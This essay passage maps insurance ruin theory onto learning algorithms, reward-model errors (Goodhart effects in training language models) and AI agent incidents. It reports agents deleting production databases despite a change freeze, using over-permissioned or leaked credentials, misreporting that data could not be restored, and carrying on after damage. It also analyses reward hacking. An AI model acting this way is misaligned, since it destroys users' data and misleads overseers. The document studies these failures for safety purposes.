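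American figures support the same conclusion. The rating agency AM Best studied property and casualty insurers in serious enough trouble that regulators stepped in. It identified a primary cause in 562 of 871 cases from 1969 to 2002, according to Insurance Journal (2004). Underpricing or deficient reserves accounted for 37.2%, rapid growth for 17.3% and alleged fraud for 8.5%. PropertyCasualty360's *Workers Comp Reserve Risk* (2011) puts underpricing and deficient reserves at about 40% and natural catastrophes at about 7% for 1969 to 2010.

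Catastrophes may have become more important since then. AM Best's *Best’s Special Report* (2026) counts 433 troubled insurers from 2000 to 2024 and gives a specific cause for 115 of them. Catastrophes caused 39 of the 115, about a third, and fraud or alleged fraud caused 25. The other 318 cases probably include few catastrophes, since a catastrophe is hard to overlook, so the overall share may be closer to 9%. Insurance Portal's *Bankruptcies in the insurance industry* reports that the Canadian compensation fund PACICC attributes about 30% of property and casualty failures in 2021 and 2022 to catastrophes. In Florida, hurricanes triggered 46 property and casualty failures over 25 years, according to Insurance Portal's *A lack of insurer failures should not lead to complacency*.

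Each of these causes breaks a different assumption of the classical model.

| Cause of failure | Assumption that it breaks |
|---|---|
| Underpricing | Premiums exceed expected claims |
| Under-reserving | The insurer knows its surplus |
| Rapid growth | New business has the same claims and the same loading as old business |
| Catastrophes | Claims are independent and arrive one at a time |
| Investment losses | Only premiums and claims change the surplus |
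| Fraud and mismanagement | Money leaves the insurer only to pay claims |

Underpricing is the most damaging of these in theory, because no reserve can make up for it.

Under-reserving has no counterpart in the model, where the insurer pays each claim in full as soon as it occurs. In reality, it may take years to learn what a claim will cost, and until then the surplus is an estimate. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Property/Casualty Insurance Company Insolvencies* (2010) examined the 30 American insurers whose reserves for 2001 proved most deficient a year later. Nine of them eventually had shortfalls larger than their entire 2001 surplus, so by the model's definition they were already ruined in 2001 without knowing it. Yet 24 of the 30 were still writing business in 2010 and were not in financial difficulty, including at least three of the nine. Their claims took so long to settle that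 they had time to raise the money.

The Academy also doubts that under-reserving is a separate cause of insolvency. Two of its earlier studies found under-reserving in 58% and 62% of insolvencies with known causes, but it often occurs with underpricing, and both can result from mismanagement.

Catastrophes come closest to the single big jump, although the jump is usually a cluster of ordinary claims. They can also ruin several insurers at once, which a model of one insurer can't capture. Insurance Business' *Revealed* reports that PACICC found 65.7% of failures occurred in groups of three or more in the same jurisdiction within three years. Catastrophes are only one possible reason for this grouping.

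### Sudden and gradual failures

In *Why do insurers fail?*, De Bandt and Overton (2020) compared failed and healthy insurers in France, Japan, Britain and the United States to see whether losses before a failure come from a sudden spike in claims or build up gradually. Among non-life insurers, low profitability predicted failure up to three years ahead, which suggests that many failures are gradual.

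The warning is weak, however. A threshold that catches almost 90% of failures also flags almost a quarter of healthy insurers. Only about 0.5% of non-life insurers in the sample fail in a given year, so fewer than one flagged insurer in 50 would fail.

In the model, a gradual decline into ruin is typical of light-tailed claims, and it happens when an insurer that charges enough has an unusual run of claims. An insurer that charges too little also declines steadily, even when its claims are normal, so a gradual decline isn't evidence that claims are light-tailed.

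Few insurers fail because of a single claim, but insurers buy reinsurance to avoid such failures, so the small number does not show that large claims are harmless. De Bandt and Overton found weak evidence that non-life insurers which pass on more of their premiums to reinsurers are more likely to fail. They interpret this as a selection effect, in which weaker insurers buy more protection.

Heavy tails may also cause some of the failures that supervisors classify as underpricing. Suppose claims have a pure Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, which is within the range of the Danish estimates. The largest 0.1% of claims then account for 10% of the expected total cost. An insurer with 1,000 past claims has a 37% chance of having seen none of these. An insurer that has seen none would typically underestimate its mean claim by about 10%, and a premium meant to include a 20% loading would include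 only about 8%. By the Embrechts–Veraverbeke formula, its ruin probability at a large reserve would be about two and a half times what it intended. With α = 1.2, the largest 0.1% of claims account for 32% of the cost, and the same insurer's premium would be below its expected claims cost, making ruin certain.

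## Heavy-tailed failure in learning algorithms

An insurer whose early claims happen to be small may set its premium too low and then lose money for years on ordinary claims. A learning algorithm can make the same kind of mistake because it also acts on estimates from limited data. For some algorithms, there are theorems about how fast the probability of a failure falls as the failure gets larger. This probability can fall slowly, giving a heavy tail, even when no single loss is large.

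### Bandit problems and regret

In each round of a bandit problem, an algorithm picks one of several options, called arms, and receives a random reward from it. The arms' average rewards are unknown, so the algorithm has to divide its rounds between trying out arms and using the one that looks best. In a clinical trial, the arms are treatments and the rounds are patients.

Regret measures how much reward the algorithm loses by not always picking the best arm. Each time it picks an arm whose average reward is Δ below that of the best arm, its regret grows by Δ. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that if an algorithm does well on every problem in a suitable class, its expected regret over n rounds must grow at least as fast as a certain multiple of log n. Much bandit research has been a search for algorithms that attain this minimum.

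One of them is KL-UCB, which gives each arm a score equal to its average reward so far plus a bonus, then picks the arm with the highest score. If rewards are normal with variance 1, the bonus in round t for an arm played k times is √(2 log t / k), so arms played less often get a larger bonus. With two arms whose mean rewards are 0.1 and 0, expected regret over a million rounds is about 276, compared with 100,000 for always choosing the worse arm.

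### A heavy tail from light-tailed rewards

Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, proved that every algorithm that attains the Lai–Robbins minimum has a heavy-tailed regret distribution. For normal rewards, and for most other continuous light-tailed ones,

P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x

for x from any small power of n up to a fixed fraction of n. The symbol ≈ means here that the ratio of the two logarithms tends to 1, so the true probability may differ from 1/x by constants or powers of log n. The Cauchy distribution has a tail of this form. Fan and Glynn call the regret distribution a truncated Cauchy, because regret over n rounds can't exceed n times the largest gap.

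This is the heaviest tail that logarithmic expected regret allows. If regret proportional to n had a probability much above (log n)/n, those cases alone would make expected regret grow faster than log n.

### How a bad start turns into a long loss

Take the two arms above, and suppose the better arm's first reward is −4.

1. The better arm's average is now −4. The worse arm's score soon settles slightly above zero, so the algorithm stops playing the better arm.

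2. Without new plays, the average stays at −4. Only the bonus √(2 log t) changes, and it grows very slowly.

3. The bonus makes up for the bad average after about 3,900 rounds. Until then, regret grows by 0.1 per round.

4. The algorithm then tries the better arm again. One ordinary reward raises its average to about −2, and the algorithm soon recovers.

The algorithm returns after about 190 rounds if the first reward is −3, and after about 281,000 if it is −5. A first reward of −y keeps the algorithm away for roughly exp(y²/2) rounds, and the probability of a reward that low is roughly exp(−y²/2). The probability of staying away for more than x rounds is therefore about 1/x. A bad average over the first few plays has the same effect.

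Fan and Glynn's proof changes the probability law, as Asmussen's proof for ruin does. They replace the best arm's rewards with rewards whose mean z is below the second-best mean. In this altered problem the algorithm is right to neglect the arm, and plays it only about log n times. So few rewards can't make the two versions of the problem very different in probability, and the original probability of neglecting the best arm is at least about

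n^(−d(z, μ₁)/d(z, μ₂)),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two best means. Here d is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q, it is the average under P of log(P/Q), and it measures how quickly data from P rule out Q. For normal rewards the ratio in the exponent is ((μ₁ − z)/(μ₂ − z))², which tends to 1 as z goes to minus infinity. The likeliest bad start is therefore very short and very bad.

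The tail is exactly 1/x only if this ratio gets arbitrarily close to 1, which it doesn't when rewards are 0 or 1. The worst possible start is then a run of zeros, which is less likely from the better arm than from the worse one. With success rates of 0.5 and 0.4, the tail of regret under KL-UCB is about x^(−1.36). This is lighter than 1/x but still a power law, and the exponent approaches −1 as the two success rates get closer.

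### Comparison with the two paths to ruin

During the long loss, regret rises steadily, by at most 0.1 per round, which resembles the decline of the insurer with exponential claims. The insurer's decline requires unfavourable claims throughout, whereas the bandit algorithm's loss requires unusually low rewards only at the start. After that, the rewards are typical, and the loss continues because of the arms the algorithm chooses.

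The opposite mistake, overrating the worse arm, would be more like the exponential insurer's ruin. The algorithm keeps playing an arm it overrates, so the mistake can last only if the arm keeps producing unusually high rewards, and the probability of this falls exponentially with the number of rounds. Fan and Glynn proved that when regret is large, the average reward from the worse arm is almost always close to its true mean.

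The bandit failure also resembles the Pareto insurer's, because a brief, rare event explains it and everything else is ordinary. But the Pareto insurer's huge claim ends the path and does all the damage, while the bandit's bad start comes at the beginning and causes almost no loss by itself. The closest match is the insurer that doesn't know its claim distribution and keeps charging too little. Both keep losing because of a wrong estimate, although the bandit algorithm eventually tests its estimate again.

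### Wrong assumptions about the rewards

KL-UCB needs an assumption about how variable the rewards are. If it assumes a variance of σ² and the true variance is σ₀², the tail becomes

P(regret > x) ≈ x^(−σ²/σ₀²).

The assumed variance determines how long the algorithm stays away after a bad start, and the true variance determines how likely the bad start is. If the true variance is twice the assumed one, the tail is about 1/√x, and expected regret grows roughly like √n or faster rather than like log n.

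Dependence between successive rewards has a similar effect, because one bad reward then tends to be followed by others. In a standard model with normal rewards, if successive rewards from an arm have correlation β, the tail is at least as heavy as x^(−(1−β)/(1+β)). For a correlation of 0.5, this bound is x^(−1/3), even if the algorithm assumes the correct variance. Fan and Glynn's simulations over several thousand rounds produced exponents close to those predicted.

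### The price of a lighter tail

More exploration lightens the tail of regret. Fan and Glynn divide the KL divergence in the algorithm by 1 + b, which for normal rewards multiplies the bonus by √(1 + b). The tail then falls at least as fast as x^(−(1+b)), and expected regret is 1 + b times as large. With b = 1, a first reward of −4 keeps the algorithm from trying that arm again for about 125 rounds instead of 3,900, but expected regret over a million rounds doubles from 276 to about 553. Fan and Glynn also show that no algorithm can guarantee this exponent throughout the class with lower expected regret, to leading order. The extra exploration keeps expected regret logarithmic if the true variance is up to 1 + b times the assumed one.

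For any fixed b the tail may still be a power law. Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2022), in *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-tailed Risk*, showed that no algorithm whose expected regret is logarithmic on every problem can avoid this. They designed another algorithm whose expected regret is of order √(n log n) on the worst problem, but whose probability of regret proportional to n is at most about exp(−a√n) for some positive a. They call this "light-tailed", although a tail like exp(−√x) is heavy under the usual definition.

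Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu (2023) worked out the full trade-off between expected regret and the probability of much larger regret in *Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits*. If the algorithm knows n in advance and is allowed expected regret of order n^β on each fixed problem, the lowest achievable probability of a much larger regret is roughly exp(−n^β), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. If it doesn't know n, the probability of regret above x is roughly exp(−x^β), which is larger than exp(−n^β) when x is well below n.

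Fan and Glynn assume that all rewards come from a family with one unknown parameter. Panda and Agrawal (2026), in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*, study a version of KL-UCB for much wider classes, including all rewards within known limits. They prove that the tail of its regret is at most about 1/x. They show that the class of bounded rewards doesn't satisfy the condition behind the exact 1/x tail, so the true tail may be lighter. For rewards that take finitely many known values, they find the exact exponent. They leave Thompson sampling, the other well-known optimised algorithm, for future work.

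In reinforcement learning, an action also affects the situation the learner faces next. *Tail Distribution of Regret in Optimistic Reinforcement Learning* (Khodadadian and Moharrami, 2025) analyses algorithms with larger exploration bonuses than usual, and finds a similar trade-off between the bounds on the mean and the tail of their regret. These are upper bounds, so they don't show that standard reinforcement learning algorithms have heavy-tailed regret.

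Research on heavy-tailed bandits studies a different problem, in which the rewards themselves are heavy-tailed and their averages are hard to estimate. *Parameter-Free Heavy-Tailed Bandits* (2026) shows that an algorithm that isn't given the tail exponent can still make regret grow more slowly than n for each fixed exponent, but not uniformly over all exponents.

### When the measured reward contains an error

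So far the algorithm has received true rewards from each arm. In other settings, the reward is only an estimate of what people want. Developers often train a language model to produce answers that a second model, called a reward model, scores highly. The reward model learns from human judgements, so its scores contain errors. To stop the language model from exploiting these errors, developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the score. The penalty is a multiple of the KL divergence between the answer distributions of the trained model and the original model.

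Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask when this penalty works. They write the measured reward as V + Y, where V is the true value of an answer and Y is the error. They prove that if the measured reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, a trained model can have an arbitrarily high average measured reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. If the true value is light-tailed, the heavy tail comes from the error, and such a model's true value is hardly higher than the original's.

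The reason is that a heavy tail lets training make extreme answers more likely with little KL divergence. Suppose the errors have the same Pareto distribution as the insurer's claims in the running example. Training can then raise the average error from 1 to 16 by giving 1% probability to errors above 1,000, at a KL divergence of 0.13. It can reach the same average at a divergence of only 0.002 by giving 0.01% probability to errors above 100,000, which leaves nearly all answers unchanged.

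With exponential errors, the same increase requires a divergence of at least 12.2, however training achieves it. Multiplying the density of the errors by exp(rx) for some r gives the smallest divergence. The density of claims changes in the same way on the path to ruin when claims are light-tailed.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true value V and the error Y are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then true value also grows without limit as the developer weakens the penalty. The best model under the penalty multiplies the probability of each answer by a constant times exp(r(V + Y)), where r increases as the penalty weakens. The exponential equals exp(rV) times exp(rY), so because V and Y are independent, the optimisation favours high true values just as it would without any error.

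These theorems establish which trained models exist or are best, but not which ones training will find. Kwa and colleagues think that in ordinary training with a fixed penalty, reward and divergence will more likely grow together, and true value may also rise. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level. Capping the reward rules out this problem but can create another where extreme outcomes matter. For example, a trading program's capped reward would not fall any further as a huge loss grew larger.

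### Two summands and one big jump

Kwa and colleagues also study a simpler kind of optimisation, which keeps only answers whose measured reward is above a threshold t. The measured reward V + Y is the sum of the true value V and an independent error Y. If Y is subexponential and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, the single big jump principle implies that a very high measured reward almost always comes from one huge error. It therefore gives almost no information about the true value, and the average of V given V + Y ≥ t tends to the ordinary average of V as t grows.

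The table shows the average true value of the answers above the threshold. V is exponential with mean 1, and the error is either Pareto, as above, or exponential with mean 1.

| Threshold t | Average V, Pareto error | Average V, exponential error |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 10.5 |
| 100 | 1.03 | 50.5 |

With exponential errors, each term makes up half of the total on average, as with two exponential claims. With Pareto errors, moderate selection helps, but strong selection undoes the gain. About one answer in 18 passes a threshold of 5, and these answers are worth more than twice the average. Only one in 150 passes a threshold of 10, and these answers are worth less.

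### Tests on reward models

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 random token sequences (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores for random tokens and Starling's for the chatbot's texts looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

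Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched directly for sequences with high scores. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's texts. It was so improbable under Llama that producing it 1% of the time would result in a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average reward by only 0.02.

This is good evidence that very high scores are not very easy to reach in these models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs. The tests also measured the whole reward rather than the error, although the whole reward would rarely be light-tailed if the error were heavy-tailed. Newer reward models could behave differently.

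### What happens without independence

Whether a reward model's errors are independent of true value matters as much as how heavy their tail is. Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that optimising against a reward model eventually lowers true performance. Light-tailed errors can't explain this if they are independent of true value, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that they aren't, and that answers with high error tend to be bad.

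They give an example in which true value stops growing because the error depends on it, even though the error is light-tailed and averages zero at every true value. True value, V, is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. A very high measured reward then almost always comes from an answer with V in that range, because the error varies more than V does. They give the limiting average of V as 0, but it is 1, because among these answers those with V near 1 need the smallest error to reach a given reward. With either limit, true value stops rising while the measured reward keeps increasing.

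El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also prove that the tail of the gap between measure and goal determines whether optimisation becomes useless for the true goal or harms it. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that goal and gap are independent. They find that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed, though this result presumably excludes dependence like that in Kwa and colleagues' example. They also give an example with a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed gap where too much optimisation does harm.

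### Noise during training

Heavy tails can also arise during training. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for neural networks, changes the parameters in many small steps to reduce the network's error. It estimates each step's direction from a random sample of data, so the steps are noisy. The parameters tend to settle in a region around a local minimum of the error, and only unusual noise moves them out.

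Wang and Rhee model the noise as independent from step to step and regularly varying with tail index α > 1. Each step is proportional to a small learning rate η. Without a limit on step size, the parameters typically leave the region in one jump. Such a jump requires noise of order 1/η, which has probability of order η^α per step, so the exit takes about η^(−α) steps.

Developers often clip large steps to a maximum length. If crossing the edge of the region takes at least j clipped steps, the exit typically happens through j large jumps, as with capped claims. The jumps have to come close together, because between jumps the parameters slide back towards the minimum. The waiting time for an exit is then of order η^(−1−(α−1)j). For α = 3, halving the learning rate multiplies this time by 8 if one jump is enough, by 32 if it takes two and by 128 if it takes three. With light-tailed noise, the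 exit comes through many slightly unusual steps, and the waiting time grows exponentially as the learning rate falls, whether or not the steps are clipped.

Many researchers think that heavy-tailed noise helps networks perform well on new data by moving them out of poor minima, so leaving a region is not necessarily a failure. In a companion paper, Wang and Rhee show that with clipping and a small learning rate, the parameters spend almost all their time around the widest minima, because narrower regions take fewer jumps to leave.

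## Accumulated harm and single catastrophic actions by AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools, for example by running commands, changing databases or sending payments. People can repair only some of the harm that agents cause. If we treat this harm like claims against an insurer, ruin theory suggests how irreversible damage would occur and what would help prevent it.

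### An agent's reserve, premium and claims

| Insurer | Agent |
|---|---|
| Reserve u | Harm that people can absorb before the damage becomes irreversible |
| Premium rate c | Rate at which people repair damage and correct the agent |
| Claim X | Loss from a single action |
| Net profit condition | Repair outpaces the average harm |
| Ruin | Irreversible damage |

The mapping is inaccurate in one respect, because an insurer's surplus can grow without limit, while repair can only restore a system to full health. A company that has fixed everything by Monday can't store extra repairs for a worse loss on Friday. The system's surplus therefore has a ceiling, b.

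With a ceiling, ruin is certain in the end, even if repair outpaces the average harm, and a larger reserve only delays it. Take the running insurer's numbers, with one loss per unit of time, an average loss of 1 and repair at a rate of 1.2. If losses are exponential, the average time to ruin from full health is

36 exp(b/6) − 5b − 35.

This is about 793,000 time units for a ceiling of 60 and about 17 billion for a ceiling of 120. If losses are Pareto, the average time is close to (1 + b/2)³ for large b, so doubling a large ceiling multiplies the average time by only about 8.

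### What each case predicts

The predictions below are inferences from the model, not findings about real agents.

If losses are light-tailed, irreversible damage usually follows a period in which harm builds up faster than people repair it, so a growing backlog of damage is a useful warning, like an insurer's falling surplus. If losses are subexponential, the agent's record usually looks normal until the action that does the damage. Checking what the agent could do, such as which credentials it holds and what they let it delete, would then be more useful than checking its record.

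As with an insurer, a larger reserve is worth much more against light-tailed losses. So is faster repair, once the reserve is large.

Capping the loss that one action can cause greatly reduces the reserve needed if losses are Pareto, even when the cap is far above ten times the average loss. If losses are exponential, a cap at ten times the average would change very little, because losses almost never exceed it.

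### Low-stakes decisions

Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, sometimes limit the problem to a low-stakes setting, where a small number of decisions never matters much, so only the system's average behaviour over a long period counts. Developers can let the system make mistakes, collect the data and retrain it before anything irreversible happens.

In one formal version, ρ is the most utility that a single decision can lose and k is the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect. Over T decisions, the system's total utility should fall short of an aligned system's by at most a constant times ρk√T, so the average shortfall per decision goes to zero as T grows. Online learning theory gives such a bound when the training problem is convex. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the bound is only a reasonable hope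 there.

The bound is useful only if ρk, the damage that the system can do before a correction, is small compared with everything at stake. In ruin theory terms, ρ is a cap on the size of each claim, and everything at stake is the reserve. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and correcting it takes a week, so k is 7,000. Even if no decision can use up more than one ten-thousandth of the reserve, a flaw that affects every decision could use up 70% of it in that week.

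Low stakes do not guarantee safety either. If people can't understand what a system is doing, harm can build up through thousands of small steps that nobody corrects. Repair then falls behind the average rate of harm, and no reserve is large enough to prevent eventual ruin.

### Decisive and accumulative existential risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) draws a similar distinction for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Under the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event causes the catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system pursuing a goal that conflicts with human survival. Under the accumulative hypothesis, a series of smaller disruptions weakens society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set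 in 2040, in which manipulation, security threats, surveillance, unemployment and the erosion of rights worsen one another.

The decisive hypothesis closely matches ruin by one big jump, but the accumulative hypothesis matches light-tailed ruin less well. An insurer with light-tailed claims and an adequate premium declines only through bad luck, and even after losing half its capital, it will probably recover. Kasirzadeh describes partial recoveries, but an overall trend towards greater fragility, which is more like an insurer whose premium doesn't cover its expected claims. The disruptions also amplify one another, whereas claims in the classical model are independent.

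A cap on single actions addresses decisive risk, but accumulated harm needs a different remedy. It is like the losses of an insurer that charges too little and needs a higher premium, which for AI agents means repairing damage faster or causing less of it. Kasirzadeh makes a conceptual argument and gives no probabilities for either path.

### Databases and home directories

Coding agents have already caused large losses with single actions. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an application that the founder of SaaStr was building, although he had declared a freeze on changes. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) recount in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* that the agent then told him he couldn't restore the data, but Replit's rollback restored it. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying he would no longer rely on what the agent told him.

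The engineer Alexey Grigorev describes another case in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was moving a website to Amazon's cloud when an agent ran a command that wiped the infrastructure behind DataTalks.Club, a course platform, and deleted the automatic backups. The root cause, according to Fortune (2026), was a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell the live system from duplicates. Kaya and colleagues report that the data was restored a day later from a copy that Amazon's support staff held internally.

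In April 2026, an agent working for PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, deleted the company's production database and the backups stored with it in a single call to the cloud provider. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Kaya and colleagues report that the agent had found an access token with excessive permissions in an unrelated file. The provider recovered the data from its own backups and now delays such deletions.

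*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory instead, because the command line reads "~" as a shortcut for that directory. In another case, a misplaced quotation mark or similar error caused a command to wipe an entire drive.

In all these cases, the size of the loss depended on what the command could reach rather than on how serious the mistake was. This is one way agents' losses could become heavy-tailed. But all three companies recovered their data, because there was a copy the agent couldn't reach. A backup works like a cap on the claim, limiting it to the outage and the repair work, but only if the same command can't delete the backup too.

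### Caps on what one action can do

Kaya and colleagues tested which protections limit the damage. Six small open-weight models worked as agents on nine database systems, in tasks with hidden hazards such as an ambiguous request to clean up. With default settings, the agents never permanently destroyed protected data in 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it deletes or empties a table. On MySQL and SQLite, they did so in 15% of trials. These figures overstate the harm, because more than half of all trials with a loss lost only a backup copy of one table. The experimenters had also cleared the MySQL log that might have restored some of the data.

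Backups limited data loss better than restricted permissions did. In a separate test without any model, a script made 22 typical mistakes on four database systems, and the vendors' minimum backup setup undid every loss of protected data. Restricted permissions eliminated the loss of original data on two systems but left it almost unchanged on four others, where agents could still delete individual records. Agents also got around the restrictions in 24 of 4,032 trials by using an administrator's password that the experimenters had left in a table.

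Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in 8, and the user could still reject the changes in the other 3.

*Insuring Every Action* (Hao-Hsuan Chen, 2026) applies the idea of a reserve directly to an agent's actions. Before each action, a program puts a conservative price on the harm it could do, and allows the action only if the price fits within the remaining budget. Otherwise it substitutes a safer action, such as logging a request to delete a table or drafting a large payment for a person to approve. The threshold for a large payment doesn't rise with the budget, so it avoids the weakness of a cap that grows with the reserve. With a small budget, the program prevented all losses when three models worked on a live database. However, an action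 that causes a loss far above its price can still exhaust the reserve.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, estimate that selective controls, such as human review of the riskiest actions, would cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. They used 1,000 real records of coding agents at work, but assigned the losses by fixed rules because they had no insurance claims data.

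### How large are the losses?

The predictions above depend on the size distribution of agents' losses, and nobody has the data to estimate it. Xu and colleagues note that no histories of settled claims for AI agents exist yet. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 public records, including 92 safety failures that involved no attacker. They left financial losses out of their analysis because too few records included them. They also warn that the registry can't give failure rates, because it doesn't count the times agents worked without incident.

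Zhong and colleagues' study of 290 public reports of agents misusing files is the closest thing to data on severity. Where the outcome is known, the damage was easy to undo in 31% of cases, took substantial effort in 29%, and was at least partly permanent in 40%. People are more likely to report serious losses, so the share of all mistakes that cause permanent damage is probably lower. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had happened, so an agent's own reports are a poor source of warnings.

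Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) report in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that from 2023 to 2025 their index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year while their index of use grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. But the largest losses have been growing. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and in 2025 a solar company sued Google over false statements, claiming they had cost it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues conclude that losses "could become heavy-tailed" if little is done to control the largest ones.

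The largest loss tends to grow as incidents become more numerous, even if their distribution stays the same, so a few record losses, each larger than the last, don't show that the tail has become heavier. If the number of incidents doubles each year, repair has to double too, or its margin over the average harm per year shrinks.

### Failures with a common cause

Agents often share a model, a cloud service or a piece of software, so their failures are not independent. Three providers supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Switching to another provider may not help much. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 96 reported incidents and found that agents based on five models from four developers repeated the reported mistakes in 18% to 33% of runs.

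*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models shared failures with a Poisson process. Incidents arrive at rate λX, where X is the total amount of AI misbehaviour, and each has probability s of disrupting a service on which many firms depend. The probability of at least one such common loss is

1 − exp(−sλX).

If sλX is 0.1, this is 9.5%. With ten times as much misbehaviour it is 63%.

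Average losses add up whether or not the losses are independent, as *R-BED* (2026) points out, but dependence affects the rest of the distribution of total losses. Xu and colleagues show the effect on a pool of insured agents. If a shared failure has probability 1% and raises the average loss per agent from 1 to 100, the overall average is 1.99 per agent. With independent failures, the actual average in a large enough pool would almost certainly be close to 1.99. With a shared failure, the standard deviation of the actual average stays near 9.85 however many agents join the pool.

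In the ruin model, a shared failure is a cluster of claims, so a cap on each agent's actions doesn't cap the total.

### When the agent changes its own losses

A more basic objection to using the model for a learning agent is that the agent's actions determine its losses, whereas the classical insurer's claims come from a fixed distribution whatever the insurer does. The agent's behaviour also changes as it learns, so its losses are neither independent nor stationary.

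*Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Yujiao Chen, 2026) models an agent that maximises expected reward, chooses repeatedly between a safe and a risky action, and can't recover if its surplus falls to zero. In one case, the safe action always gains 1, while the risky one gains 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise loses 30. The risky action gains 5.1 on average, yet the best policy is to play safe whenever the surplus is below 30. In another case, the safe action always loses 16 and the risky one loses 18 on average. The best policy near zero is then to gamble, because only a lucky win can postpone ruin, so losses become more variable as the reserve runs out.

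The exact ruin formulas don't hold for such an agent, but an exponential bound can. The martingale proof of Lundberg's inequality still works if exp(−rU) doesn't grow on average, whatever has happened so far. Suppose that unused repair accumulates, as in the original model, and that people repair 1.2 units of damage for each action. Suppose also that no action can cost more than 10, and that the next action costs at most 1 on average after any history. Under these limits, the worst case for the bound is an agent whose losses are always either 0 or 10. The exponent is then the positive solution of

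exp(−1.2r) · (0.9 + 0.1 exp(10r)) = 1,

which is about 0.040. A reserve of 173 keeps the ruin probability below 1 in 1,000, however the agent learns.

Software outside the agent's control can enforce a cap on each action, but the limit on the average loss is harder to guarantee. If retraining or a new environment raises the average loss above the repair rate and nobody stops the agent, the bound fails and ruin may become certain even with the cap. Developers could stop an agent whose recent losses are high, but the agent would do more damage before they noticed.

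### Testing for rare failures

Testing an agent on random tasks can miss rare failures. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, note that it takes at least 1/ε trials to show that a failure rate is below ε. They imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles without one. The company would have to test its car for at least 100 million miles. Even then, a car that averages one accident per 100 million miles would have a 37% chance of completing the test without an accident. Reducing that chance to 5% would take 300 million miles of testing.

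The problem is worse when rare failures account for most of the cost. Suppose one in a million of an agent's actions costs 10 million dollars and the rest cost nothing. The average loss is 10 dollars per action, but 99% of tests with 10,000 actions would show no loss.

Agents fail more often early in training, so Uesato and colleagues trained a network on those early failures to predict which starting conditions are dangerous, then tested the finished agent on the conditions with the highest predicted risk. With a simulated humanoid that had to stay upright, they found a fall after a median of 33 attempts, compared with 110,000 for random testing. With a simulated car, they found a failure after 5 attempts instead of 1,000. They could also estimate the overall failure rate by testing dangerous conditions more often and giving those results less weight to compensate, much as Siegmund's method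 does for ruin. The search works only if the finished agent fails in situations like those where it failed early in training.

Wang and colleagues build their tests for language-model agents from real incidents instead. For each incident, they create a copy that contains the reported hazard and a control that is identical except that the hazard is removed. In the Replit case, the hazard is a set of software tests that use the live database, while the control's tests use a temporary one. Current models wiped the live data in about half of the runs with the hazard and in none of the 15 control runs. Of the 72 incidents in the collection that caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker.

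These agents often fail when the hazard is present, so failures may be rare in practice mainly because the hazard is rare. Suppose the hazard occurs in one task in 10,000 and the agent then does harm a quarter of the time. A tester would need about 120,000 random tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure, but only 11 tasks with the hazard built in. To estimate the failure rate in practice from those 11 tasks, the tester would still have to know how often the hazard occurs. Tests based on past incidents also can't find a hazard that nobody has reported yet.

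A few runs without harm are also weak evidence that an agent is safe. Wang and colleagues calculate that an agent that does no harm in 15 runs with a hazard could still have a true harm rate of about 20%.

### Training against the worst outcomes

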